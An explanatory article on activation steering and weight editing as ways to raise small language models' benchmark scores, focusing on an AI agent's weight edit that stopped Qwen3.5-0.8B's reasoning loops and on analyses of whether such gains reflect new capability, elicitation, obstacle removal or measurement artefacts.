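# Activation steering and weight editing as ways to improve language model capabilities

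## What activation steering and weight editing change in a model

A large language model runs on weights, a fixed set of numbers learned in training. The usual way to make the model better at a task is to train it further. Activation steering and weight editing are lighter alternatives. Activation steering adds a vector to the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, without changing the weights. Weight editing permanently changes a small, chosen part of the weights. Both methods grew largely out of interpretability research, the study of what happens inside neural networks, and much of the early work used them to change a model's tone, topic or behaviour. More recent work uses them to raise scores on tests of mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge.

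Small changes to a model can produce surprisingly large gains in reported accuracy. *Steering Out of the Loop* (Yang, Wang and Bai, 2026) examines a case in which an AI agent changed 0.016% of the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open-weight model, and its reported accuracy on 500 competition problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. It is harder to tell whether a jump like that means the model became any better at mathematics.

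### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The model keeps one running vector per token, which is just the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has 24 layers, the vector has 1,024 entries, according to *A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026).

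Each layer makes two additions, one from its attention block and one from its MLP block (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, an old name for a simple neural network). *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the whole update in one line:

h (after the layer) = h (before it) + attention output + MLP output

The attention block consists of several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between tokens. For the current token, each head assigns a proportion to that token and to each earlier one, mixes information from their streams in those proportions, multiplies the mixture by its own output matrix, and adds the result to the current token's stream.

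The MLP block works on one token at a time. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the steps. A first matrix multiplies the stream, and a simple non-linear function turns the product into a list of values, one for each "neuron". (Many recent models use a third matrix here as a gate, which makes no difference to what follows.) Then the output matrix multiplies the list of neuron values and the result goes into the stream. The output matrix has one column per neuron, so the last step amounts to

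MLP output = n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃ + …

where n₁ is the value of the first neuron and w₁ is its column. A neuron with a value of zero adds nothing. A neuron with a high value adds a lot of its column, always in the same direction. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed reading the block as a kind of memory: the first matrix matches patterns in the text, and each column of the output matrix holds what the model should add when its pattern turns up. That reading is the reason why so many weight edits go to the output matrix. Heads and neurons together are the *components* of the model.

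After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The software draws a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Raising a setting called temperature makes the draw more likely to pick less probable tokens.

Weight editing changes the model's weights, which are the entries of all these matrices and are the same for every text. Activation steering changes the activations, which the model computes from the weights and one particular text, and which change with every token. The activations include the residual stream, the outputs of the attention heads and the values of the neurons.

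### Steering: adding a vector while the model runs

At a chosen layer, and at chosen tokens, steering replaces the stream h by

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the steering vector, which has as many entries as h, and α is a single number that sets the steering strength. The remaining layers process h′ as they would have processed h. Researchers often compute v by running the model on two groups of texts, averaging the activations in each group and subtracting one average from the other. They can also train v. Steering can be applied at one token or at all of them. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) explains that repeating it at every new token lets the vector influence the whole response.

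All of this costs very little. For Qwen3.5-0.8B one steering vector is 1,024 numbers, and applying it takes 1,024 additions per token in a model whose language part has 752 million weights. The awkward part is practical, since the software that runs the model has to give access to its inside, which an ordinary chat interface does not. Steering lasts exactly as long as the software keeps adding the vector. Stop adding it and the next response comes from the original model, with nothing to repair. (Stopping halfway through a response is less clean, because the text and the stored computations from the steered half remain in play.)

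Steering tends to go wrong in the choice of α. The effect of a given α depends on the length of the vector h. A push of length 5 is large if h has length 10 but hardly noticeable if h has length 500. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) cites several works that found steering fragile and very sensitive to strength, with one fixed α often doing poorly across varied inputs. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied α in Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. They measured each model's leaning towards a target concept separately from its "utility", its tendency to give a coherent answer that fits the task. The leaning rose with strength and then levelled off. Utility was generally highest near α = 0 and fell as the push grew in either direction. They attribute this to large pushes moving the activations out of the region that training prepared the later layers to handle.

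This result is discouraging for anyone hoping to raise a test score, since a vector has to improve performance on the task by more than it reduces general competence. But the vectors in that study targeted concepts and personality traits, not capabilities. The result is therefore a reason for caution about steering strength, but it doesn't settle whether steering can make a model more capable.

### Weight edits: changing the matrices

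A weight edit replaces a matrix W by

W′ = W + ΔW

where ΔW is zero everywhere except in the chosen part. ΔW can come from a formula, or from training that adjusts only the chosen weights and freezes everything else.

*SWEET* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts from mathematics problems that a model solves, adds irrelevant information that makes it fail, and computes the direction d in which the activations shift. It then selects the heads and neurons that add most along d and removes the part of their output that points that way, using the formula ΔW = −ddᵀW, with d scaled to length 1. For example, suppose the stream has two entries, d is (0, 1), and a neuron's column is (1, 2). The edit changes the column to (1, 0). When the neuron's value is 3, it now adds (3, 0) to the stream instead of (3, 6). When its value is 0, it still adds nothing.

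A plain steering vector adds the same αv whether or not any neuron is active, whereas the effect of a weight edit is ΔW multiplied by the current activations, so it varies with the text. Some weight edits multiply activations that hardly vary, however, and so act almost like a constant steering vector. The output of a head or neuron is a vector in the same space as v, so researchers can also use a steering direction to choose which components to edit, as *Steer2Edit* (2026) does.

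Fu and colleagues tested steering and weight editing on the same problems. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, average accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks with distracting information added was 46.1% for the unmodified model, 52.7% with steering and 61.5% with the full weight edit. On the original problems, the figures were 60.0%, 63.2% and 63.3%, so the edit had a clear advantage over steering only when the distracting information was present. Some of this advantage came from the full edit's use of two directions. An edit using one direction, applied only to attention heads, reached 55.6% on the problems with distracting information.

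The extra work in a weight edit is in finding it. Once the new weights are saved, the model runs on ordinary software at the same speed as before and needs no access to its activations. The edit stays in the saved file and applies to every prompt, including those where it does nothing or makes the output worse. To undo it, one can subtract ΔW, but going back to a copy of the original is safer. Models store weights at low precision, so subtraction may not restore the original weights exactly. When Syed added an edit of 1,398 weights and rounded the result, one of those weights came out unchanged.

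Activation steering and weight editing differ greatly in how many numbers they require. By Xu and colleagues' general formulas, changing a whole matrix with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns takes 1,048,576 numbers, while a steering vector at its output takes 1,024. An edit confined to a few columns falls in between.

### Prompting, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and LoRA

Anyone who wants a better score has more familiar options, and steering or editing has to compete with them.

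Prompting changes only the input text, for instance by adding an instruction or a few worked examples. It needs no access to the model's weights or activations, but the model has to process the extra tokens every time.

Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on example answers. An optimiser makes many small changes to the weights, each making the next token of the example answer a little more probable.

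In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead of training on example answers. A program or another model scores its answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, can do either kind of training with fewer trained numbers. It freezes W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is ΔW. For the square matrix above, a rank-16 LoRA trains 32,768 numbers instead of about a million, but their product can still change every entry of W. Syed's rank-16 LoRA changed 409 million of the 873 million weights in Qwen3.5-0.8B.

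Fine-tuning also produces a ΔW, but the term "weight edit" covers only changes to chosen weights, not training the entire model. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) describes a "parametric continuum" that runs from prompts, which disappear when the conversation ends, through activation vectors to lasting weights. The continuum is useful for understanding how the methods relate, but it does little to show which works best.

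### Two meanings of "task vector"

Researchers in this field use terms loosely. Some call prompting "steering", and *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) uses the same word for changes to weights. The most confusing term is "task vector", which has two established meanings.

Ilharco and colleagues define a task vector as τ = θ₁ − θ₀, where θ₀ is a model's weights before fine-tuning on a task and θ₁ is its weights afterward. The vector has one entry for every weight in the model. Adding it to θ₀ gives the fine-tuned model, and multiplying it by a factor λ first makes the change weaker or stronger. It can also be added to a different model with the same architecture. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain that this works best when the models share a starting point, because further training from common weights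 usually moves them only a little and each hidden unit keeps roughly the role it had. Two networks trained separately may do the same job with their units in a different order, in which case adding weights entry by entry makes no sense.

A year later, *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) used the name "task vector" for an activation. When a model's prompt contains several examples of a task, such as countries paired with their capitals, the activations come to contain a single vector that represents the task. Inserting that vector while the model processes a new question makes it perform the task without the examples. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) found closely related vectors, which it called function vectors, and traced them to a small number of attention heads. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation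 in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) uses "function vectors" for both.

In a small model, an activation vector has about a thousand entries, while a vector of weight differences has hundreds of millions. Adding an activation vector to a running model is steering. From here on, "task vector" means only the difference between weights.

### The benchmarks

Five tests come up again and again.

- GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic; its test set has 1,319 of them, each with a number as its answer.
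- MATH-500 is a selection of 500 problems from MATH, a larger collection of problems in the style of school mathematics competitions.
- IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas.
- MMLU has four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to college physics, so pure guessing scores about 25%.
- TruthfulQA asks 817 questions that invite a popular misconception, and measures how often the model avoids repeating it.

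### Four explanations of a higher score

Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 multiplication problems right. After someone steers it or edits its weights, it gets 70 right, including 32 × 42 = 1,344, which it used to get wrong. There are four quite different possible explanations for this improvement.

The model may have gained a *new capability*. In that case, it had no working method for multiplying two-digit numbers before the change, and it failed on 32 × 42 under every prompt and setting, even after repeated attempts. Now it has a method that also works on other numbers.

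The change may instead be *elicitation*, which brings out a latent capability, one that the model had but did not show in ordinary use. In that case, the model could already multiply 32 by 42 if it wrote out 32 × 40 and 32 × 2 and added them, but by default it answered immediately and was usually wrong. The steering vector makes it write out the steps, and the instruction "work step by step" might have worked just as well.

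*Obstacle removal* means fixing a fault that gets in the model's way. Here the model writes out the steps and reaches 1,344, but then repeats "let me check that again" until it hits its token budget, the limit on how much it may write, so the grader never receives a final answer. An edit that stops the repetition raises the score without changing how the model multiplies.

The improvement in the last story is a *measurement artefact*. The model used to write "1,344" with a comma, the grading program accepted only "1344", and the edit happened to remove commas. The edit didn't change the model's arithmetic or remove anything that kept the model from using it. A difference small enough to be luck is also a measurement artefact, which is why statistical tests matter. Scoring rules can shift real results in the same way. When Syed re-ran the agent's edit of Qwen3.5-0.8B on MATH-500, the same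 responses scored 52.1% if only finished answers counted and 55.7% if correct answers in unfinished responses counted as well.

Elicitation and obstacle removal improve a model for its users, but getting these improvements may not require changing its weights or activations. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 edit Qwen3.5-0.8B. Part of the edit had the same effect as raising the sampling temperature, which most users can do themselves, and that part alone produced nearly all of the gain on IFEval.

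Yang and colleagues make a simpler distinction between ability that an intervention releases and ability that it adds. Released ability includes both elicitation and obstacle removal. They tested what the unedited Qwen3.5-0.8B could already do on problems where it always ran out of tokens. For each problem, they sampled 32 answers, four under each of eight changes to how the model generates text, such as raising the temperature or switching off its reasoning mode. They counted a problem as one the model could already solve if any finished answer was correct.

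The weakness of any such test is that the measured reach depends on the number of samples, and is smaller with 32 than with 3,000. A problem that looks newly solvable may be one that the original model solves very rarely, and on multiple-choice questions, enough guesses will produce the right answer to nearly any problem. Yang and colleagues therefore sample the unedited model again and count how many problems outside its measured reach it now solves. The edited model has to solve more of those problems than this to show that the edit added something.

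## A weight edit that stopped a small model's reasoning loops

The jump from 7.9% to 48.1% on MATH-500 comes from an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model from OpenAI, to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics without training it. Astra worked in a Python session with the small model's weights loaded. Astra had practice problems and could run the model up to 50 times, each time on a batch of texts. It could not use gradients, which ordinary training uses to work out how to change each weight. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the prompt mentioned looping as a possible fault but did not specify a remedy.

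Qwen3.5-0.8B has a reasoning mode, in which it writes out its thinking before it answers. In that mode it tends to repeat the same few lines until it runs out of tokens, and its own documentation warns about this. With a token budget of 32,768, nearly all of its responses to MATH-500 ended that way. Astra's edit changed the results as follows:

| | Unedited | Edited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 accuracy | 7.9% | 48.1% |
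| GSM8K accuracy | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval accuracy | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 responses that hit the token budget | 93.0% | 33.1% |

The IFEval row is a useful clue to what the edit changed. Astra was working on mathematics, but IFEval tests instructions such as leaving out commas or writing at least 300 words. These have nothing to do with mathematics, though a model that never stops thinking will still fail them.

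### How Astra made the edit

*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) reconstructs the method from the complete logs that Takehi and colleagues released. Astra first wrote four pairs of short texts. In each pair, one text showed reasoning that made progress, and the other showed the same reasoning stuck in a loop. Astra had Qwen process the eight texts, averaged the residual stream separately over the productive and looping texts, and subtracted the productive average from the looping one. Scaling the difference to length 1 gave a direction u in which the stream shifts when the model loops.

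Astra then turned to the output matrices of the MLP blocks. For a neuron's column w, the product u·w measures how far the column points along u. Astra replaced columns by

w′ = w − α(u·w)u

This edit multiplies the part of the column that points along u by 1 − α. Setting α = 1 removes that part, as Fu and colleagues' edit did, and larger values reverse its direction. For example, if u is (0, 1), then α = 6 turns the column (1, 2) into (1, −10). A neuron that used to push the model towards looping now pushes it away five times as hard.

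Astra found its settings by trial and error, testing each version on a fresh batch of problems from the GSM8K and MATH training sets:

| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy on practice problems |
| --- | --- |
| None | about 9% |
| All columns, α = 1 | 33% |
| All columns, α = 2 | 43% |
| All columns, α = 3 | 48% |
| Random direction instead of u | 12.5% |
| 64 columns per layer, α = 6 | 55% |

The random control matters because any disturbance might get a model out of a loop. A random direction barely helped. Each row used different problems, so the increase from 48% to 55% could be partly luck, but luck is a much less likely explanation for the gap between 12.5% and 33%.

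The final edit used the 64 columns in each of two layers that wrote the most along u on looping text. Each column has 1,024 entries, so the edit covers 64 × 1,024 × 2 = 131,072 weights. By Barry's reading of the logs, Astra took about 15 minutes to find u and about eight hours to choose the columns and α. Franzen (2026), in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*, reports that the whole attempt lasted 20.3 hours, of which a service failure accounted for 4.7. In that time Astra ran Python 80 times over 158 turns of conversation.

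### The edit as steering with a variable strength

The edit changes weights, but its effect on the model is steering. To see why, start from the MLP output, n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + …. The edit turns each column wⱼ into wⱼ + vⱼu, where vⱼ = −α(u·wⱼ) for the chosen columns and zero for the rest. The new output is then

n₁(w₁ + v₁u) + n₂(w₂ + v₂u) + … = old output + (v₁n₁ + v₂n₂ + …)u = old output + (v·n)u

The edit is a rank-one change, ΔW = uvᵀ, which means every column of ΔW is a multiple of the steering vector u. The vector v holds one number for each of the block's 3,584 neurons, and v·n is the steering strength, which the model recomputes at every token.

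For the earlier column (1, 2) with α = 6, the entry in v is −6 × 2 = −12. When the neuron's value is 3, the edit adds −36u. Summed over the 64 neurons, the edit always adds −6 times their current combined output along u, so the neurons that detect the loop also supply the push against it.

Syed found that the neurons write along u even in responses that finish, but push about 50% harder during a loop. In layer 15, the average push was 0.098 on looping text and 0.063 on responses that finished, and in layer 19 it was 0.129 against 0.091. TabbyML's *Weight-Space Playground*, an interactive demonstration, shows a sharper contrast within single responses, with a push two to four times bigger inside the loop than in the rest of the response, based on four recorded loops and one control. The neurons' combined effect on the stream is still large. On looping text, Syed found that the edit cut the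 cosine similarity between the stream and u (1 would mean that they point the same way, 0 that they are unrelated) from about 0.21 to 0.065 at layer 15.

If the neurons feeding the edited columns hardly vary, v·n hardly varies either, so the strength is effectively fixed. Syed found a near-perfect example by training just four columns in the attention blocks of Qwen3.5-0.8B's first three layers. The activations that multiply these columns are almost constant: one averages 2.24, with a standard deviation of 0.18. He then added three fixed vectors, one per layer, to the unedited model. On the first 96 problems of MATH-500, accuracy was 45.8% with the vectors, 42.7% with the trained columns, and 11.5% for the unedited model. The vectors ended somewhat fewer loops, with 57 responses finishing compared with 69 for the trained columns.

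Writing the edit as (v·n)u also separates the choice of the direction u from the choice of the list v, which determines when to push along u. Wang and colleagues made the edit more effective by keeping Astra's u and training v, which they call a "sensing vector". Barry computed v without training. He labelled tokens in the unedited model's responses as looping or productive, then set up a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear goal and linear constraints. The constraints required v·n to be clearly negative at looping tokens and close to zero at productive ones. No v satisfies every constraint, so violations carry a penalty. Among the candidates, the linear program favours the v whose entries have the smallest total size, which tends to leave most of them at exactly zero. Barry kept eight columns per layer and solved the program again. Each solution took about a minute.

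| | Weights changed | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | 0 | 7.0% | 14.1% | 22.9% |
| Astra's edit | 130,188 | 50.9% | 68.2% | 61.9% |
| Linear program, Astra's u | 16,291 | 51.7% | 69.6% | 59.7% |
| Linear program, u from the model's own responses | 16,271 | 47.8% | 65.4% | 60.4% |

Rounding left some of Astra's 131,072 weights unchanged. For the last row, Barry used a simple repetition detector to sort the model's own text and did not need a language model to write examples. He kept Astra's choice of layers, so this row still depends in small part on Astra's search.

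It is less clear how much the quality of u matters. Wang and colleagues found that Astra's short invented texts gave a substantially better direction than Qwen's real responses. In Barry's results, the difference is about four points on each mathematics test and zero on IFEval. Yang and colleagues' "textbook edit" took u from the model's own responses, used the same column formula as Astra's, and reached only 27.4% on MATH-500. Barry also took u from the model's own responses and got 47.8%. The two edits may differ in other ways, but a well-chosen v can apparently make up for much of what a poorer u loses.

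### Finished answers and correct answers

To see where the 40 points came from, split the score. Let f be the share of responses that finish, p the share of finished responses that are right, and r the share of cut-off responses that the grader marks as right anyway. Then

accuracy = f × p + (1 − f) × r

After the edit, 33.1% of responses hit the token budget, so f is 66.9%. p is therefore at most 48.1 / 66.9, or about 72%, and it is lower if any cut-off responses received credit.

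The same calculation does not work for the unedited model, because only 7.0% of its responses finished but its reported score was 7.9%. Even if every finished response was correct, at least 0.9 points must have come from responses that never ended. Syed's comparison explains how this could happen. He lists the published scores under a rule that takes the last answer the model put in a box, whether or not the response finished. A correct boxed answer can therefore count even if the model continues rechecking it for 30,000 tokens.

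Later runs measured p directly. Yang and colleagues found that 98.6% of the unedited model's finished answers to MATH-500 were right. Syed found that 67.8% of the edited model's responses finished and that 76.8% of those were right. The 76.8% is above the 72% ceiling because the edited model also scored higher overall in his run. Under the published scoring rule, it scored 55.7% in his run, 51.7% in Yang and colleagues' run, and 51.0% in its own documentation. Since identical weights produced scores 4.7 points apart, a difference of three or four points between two methods could come from variation between runs.

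f rose almost tenfold while p fell. The whole gain came from finishing more answers, because a model that finishes 7% of its answers cannot score much above 7%, however good its mathematics is. The fall in p could mean either that the edit damaged the model's reasoning or that the unedited model only ever finished the easy problems. Yang and colleagues compared the edited and unedited models on 68 problems where the unedited model sometimes finishes and sometimes loops. When the edit got a looping response to finish, the answer was right 97.8% of the time, compared with 98.5% for the unedited model's own finished answers. That difference is well within chance, so there is no sign of damage on these problems.

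A larger token budget barely helped the unedited model. When Yang and colleagues raised the limit to 81,920 tokens, it finished only one of its 454 cut-off responses. The edited model finished 69 of its 145, 25 of them correctly, so many of the responses still cut off after the edit can finish if given more tokens. *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026) describes the original fault a little differently, as one that made the model fail any problem needing more than 32,000 tokens. If that were the fault, the larger budget would have fixed it.

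The edit removes an obstacle. Takehi and colleagues describe it similarly, writing that it "lets the model finish answers it could already work out".

### What decoding settings achieve without an edit

If loops are the obstacle, other ways of ending them should raise the score too. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, pointed out three days after publication that Takehi and colleagues had not compared the edit with cheaper remedies such as different decoding settings, meaning the settings that control how the software generates text. Yang and colleagues made that comparison with their eight decoding changes. Some of the results:

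| Qwen3.5-0.8B | MATH-500 | GSM8K | Mean tokens per MATH-500 response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited, original settings | 7.6% | 13.7% | 30,900 |
| Temperature 1.0 instead of 0.6 | 17.6% | 33.2% | 29,600 |
| Penalty on repeated tokens | 22.8% | 43.1% | 27,000 |
| Thinking stopped when a detector finds a loop | 33.6% | 53.0% | 10,900 |
| Reasoning mode off | 48.6% | 58.1% | 8,300 |
| Astra's edit, original settings | 51.7% | 67.6% | 21,900 |

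Switching off the reasoning mode, which any user of the model can do, recovers 93% of the edit's gain on MATH-500 and 82% on GSM8K. Setting the temperature to 1.0, as the model's developers recommend, more than doubles the unedited score. *Edits Without Abilities (2026)*, a later test of the same editing approach on a small vision-language model, calls the unedited model a "pathological baseline". That seems fair, because the edit's 40-point gain is real but is measured against one of the worst ways of running this model.

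With a decoding change, the unedited model could match the edited model's score while solving different problems, so Yang and colleagues also compared results on individual problems. On 426 of the MATH-500 problems, the unedited model hit its token budget in all four attempts. The edited model gave 747 correct answers to these problems, and 97.7% of those answers were to problems that the unedited model also solved under at least one of the eight decoding changes. On GSM8K, the figure was 99.3%.

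That left 101 problems on each test that the unedited model had not solved in 32 attempts. The edited model solved 36 of them on MATH-500 and 41 on GSM8K in 32 attempts of its own. The unedited model solved 55 and 59 when given 32 more attempts with its reasoning mode off, so the edited model's results may not reflect new capability. The edited model still solved fewer after Yang and colleagues corrected for how many answers each model had finished.

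The comparison can miss real improvements. Yang and colleagues also trained a copy of the small model on solutions from a much larger one, as a case where the model should have learned something. Their test detected the improvement on GSM8K but not on MATH-500, so it would miss an improvement of that size on MATH-500. On the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with about ten options per question, they could not rule out that the edit made as many as eight of 185 questions newly solvable.

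A single response from the edited model is still more likely to be right than one under the best decoding change, by 3.1 points on MATH-500, 9.3 on GSM8K and 8.6 on the MMLU-Pro questions. But the edit uses 2.6 times as many tokens as turning reasoning mode off on MATH-500, and 7.8 times as many on GSM8K. Yang and colleagues used those tokens instead to generate four short responses with reasoning mode off, and took the most common answer. This vote scored 56.1% on MATH-500, above the edit's 51.7%, and tied with the edit on GSM8K. On the MMLU-Pro questions, the edit scored 5.5 points higher than the vote.

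If the edit helps only by letting the model finish its answers, it should help little where finished answers are often wrong. MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, is a good test of this because only 48.7% of the unedited model's finished answers are right. The edit added 3.5 points to the MedQA score, and raising the temperature to 1.0 added 2.0.

### Edits found by gradient descent

Takehi and colleagues did not let Astra use gradients, so their work does not show what gradients would have found. Syed had Qwen3.5-0.8B answer MATH training problems with its reasoning mode off, kept the correct answers, and rewrote each one as a short stretch of thinking followed by a final answer. He then found which weights had the largest gradients on these examples and trained only those.

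A few were enough. With 4,096 tokens, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 15.4% to 42.9% when he trained 1,398 weights, and to 39.0% with only 140. Fifty training examples did nearly as well as 7,111, and training on them took about two minutes on one GPU. As a random control, Syed trained 1,398 weights in random positions and got 16.3%. But when he trained 139,750 random weights, about as many as Astra edited, he got 43.4%, nearly the same as with the same number of well-chosen ones. Localisation matters for a tiny edit, then, but at the size of Astra's edit, training can end the loops from almost anywhere. (This does not conflict with Astra's own random control, which applied a formula with a random direction and involved no training.)

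The unedited model's 15.4% in this test needs care, since only one or two of its 500 responses finished. Nearly all of that score is credit for unfinished responses. Syed therefore also ran the edits under the original settings, with 32,768 tokens, and counted only finished answers. Splitting those scores into f and p shows how differently the edits work. The first two rows come from Yang and colleagues' runs and the others from Syed's:

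| Qwen3.5-0.8B on MATH-500 | Finished (f) | Right when finished (p) | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | 7.1% | 98.6% | 7.0% |
| Unedited, reasoning mode off | 85.9% | about 57% | 48.6% |
| Astra's edit | 67.8% | 76.8% | 52.1% |
| Syed's 1,398-weight edit | 87.6% | 52.2% | 45.7% |
| Astra's edit plus Syed's 139,750-weight edit at half strength | 91.8% | 67.8% | 62.2% |

Whether Syed's small edit or Astra's edit is better depends on the token budget. Syed's makes the model stop early, and half of its responses use fewer than 1,200 tokens. With a budget of 4,096 tokens, it scores 39.5%, compared with 6.7% for Astra's. The median response under Astra's edit is about 23,000 tokens long, and that edit only scores higher once the budget reaches somewhere between 16,000 and 32,000 tokens.

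The combination in the last row scores 10 points higher than Astra's edit and uses about half the tokens. Syed chose half strength by comparing three values on MATH-500 itself, so 62.2% is probably somewhat too high, though quarter strength also scored 59.8%. At full strength the combination scored only 49.7%. Nearly every response finished, but the median length fell to 1,068 tokens, which suggests that the model was stopping before it had worked out the answer.

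Syed's explanation is that Astra's edit improves how the model reasons, while a weakened version of his own makes it stop once it is done. The first claim goes beyond the evidence. On problems where both finish, Yang and colleagues found the edited model no more accurate than the unedited model with a loop detector or a higher temperature. If Astra's edit leaves the model's long reasoning intact and Syed's cuts it short, that is enough to explain the results. With the reasoning mode off, Syed's edits barely changed accuracy on MATH-500 (40.2% to 41.4%, against 41.0% for the unedited model), which also suggests that the edits add no mathematical skill. They may make the model worse at programming. On HumanEval, a test of short coding problems, accuracy with the reasoning mode off fell from 34.1% to 29.3% under the larger edit, though the drop could be due to chance.

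### Repeat attempts and the claim of "native" editing

Takehi and colleagues gave Astra the same task on Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely loops. Maier reports that Gemma's score rose from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. This fits Takehi and colleagues' interpretation that Astra can remove obstacles but not add ability. However, this is only one comparison, and Gemma 3 270M also has less than a third as many weights as Qwen3.5-0.8B, so looping is not the only difference.

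The success on Qwen3.5-0.8B also rests on a single attempt. Takehi and colleagues varied how often Astra could run the model, with one attempt at each setting, and the results were erratic. With 25 runs instead of 50, Astra reached only 14.1% on MATH-500 and 39.9% on IFEval, where it had managed 49.0% with 10 runs. Yang and colleagues have since given the task to two other agents. GPT-6.1 Sol found an edit that gained 35.1 points on MATH-500, and Claude Opus 5.5 found one that gained 25.7. Both edits differ from Astra's. Finding some edit that stops the loops evidently doesn't take much luck, though reaching Astra's score may take more.

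Debate over the experiment has focused more on Astra than on Qwen. Takehi and colleagues present the edit as an example of frontier models "natively reading and writing neural network weights" better than they would expect of people or conventional algorithms. They predict that language models will soon optimise weights by reasoning about them. Their strongest evidence comes from much smaller networks. Without tools, Astra read the 17,253 weights of a game-playing network and correctly named the game. In a single reply, it also rewrote 3.5% of the weights of a network that could not get a simulated car over an obstacle, raising the network's success rate from 0% to 100%.

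Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objects that reading raw weights and writing programs to work with them are different techniques under one name. Astra read raw numbers without tools only on networks of 17,000 to 172,000 weights. On every language model it wrote Python programs, and on Qwen it could also run the model and check its edits on practice problems. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, also wants the two abilities treated separately. Goedecke adds that a competent human researcher would have fixed the loops with the same steps, and Wang and colleagues compare Astra to a clever researcher using known steering methods.

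The logs mostly support the critics. Astra computed u from the model's activations on eight texts, and it chose α and the columns by testing one version after another. It used the weights mainly to compute u·w, which takes one line of code. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, warns that an edit that raises a benchmark score may come from search rather than understanding. Astra spent 15 minutes finding the direction and eight hours on trial and error, which looks a lot like search.

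Still, the critics' case is easier to make now that the result is known. Astra started from a general request and a hint about repetition. It diagnosed the fault, wrote its own contrasting texts, and found that overshooting works better than removal. Its final edit scored far above Yang and colleagues' standard version. This counts as weight-space programming under the paper's definition, which rules out training loops and gradients. But it doesn't show Astra finding the fault by reading a language model's raw weights, which is what most people would take "native" to mean.

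## Steering vectors computed from contrasting examples

Astra's edit uses a looping direction, which is computed by subtracting one average activation from another. This is the most widely used way to get a steering vector, and it needs no training. It is also called the mean-difference method, difference of means or contrastive activation addition.

### The mean-difference method

The method has five steps.

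1. Choose two contrasting groups of texts, such as correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems, or questions with and without an instruction to reason step by step.
2. Run the model on every text and record the residual stream at one layer, usually at the last token.
3. Average each group and subtract one average from the other to get v.
4. Try several layers and several values of α on development problems, which are separate from the final test, and keep the best combination.
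5. When the model runs on new problems, replace h by h + αv at the chosen layer.

For example, suppose the stream has three entries. On two correct solutions it is (2, 5, 1) and (4, 3, 1), and on two incorrect ones it is (1, 3, 2) and (1, 5, 4). The averages are (3, 4, 1) and (1, 4, 3), so v = (2, 0, −2). With α = 0.5, steering turns a new stream (1, 6, 3) into (2, 6, 2). The second entry varies from text to text but has the same average in both groups, so steering does not change it.

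The subtraction keeps every average difference between the groups, including unwanted ones. *RealControlBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering methods, takes its correct solutions from GPT-5.1 and its contrasting ones from the small model under test, so the resulting vector may capture GPT-5.1's style as well as its correctness. Generating both groups with one model avoids this problem.

Step 4 is easy to get wrong, because if many strengths are tried on the test itself, the best score will overstate how well that strength works. *RealControlBench* avoids this by computing the vector from 160 MATH-500 problems, choosing the layer and strength on another 60, and testing once on the remaining 280. The range of useful strengths can be narrow. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) found that vectors for mathematical concepts had no effect below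 a small range of strengths and produced incoherent text above it. Vectors for emotions reportedly have large effects at a strength where the mathematical vectors had none, so a good α for one vector is a poor guide to the right α for another.

### Inference-time intervention and truthfulness

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to use steering to raise a model's score on a truthfulness test. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read activations, on questions with answers labelled true or false, to find attention heads whose outputs differ between true and false answers. While the model generated text, they shifted the outputs of a limited number of these heads in the direction associated with true answers.

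On Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA model fine-tuned to follow instructions, truthfulness on TruthfulQA rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. Alpaca could have improved without learning any facts, since it only had to stop repeating misconceptions. The intervention most likely elicited knowledge the model already had, because the probes worked only if the activations already distinguished true from false answers. Li and colleagues also found a trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness, which is unsurprising because a model can avoid saying false things by saying less.

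### Control vectors for reasoning

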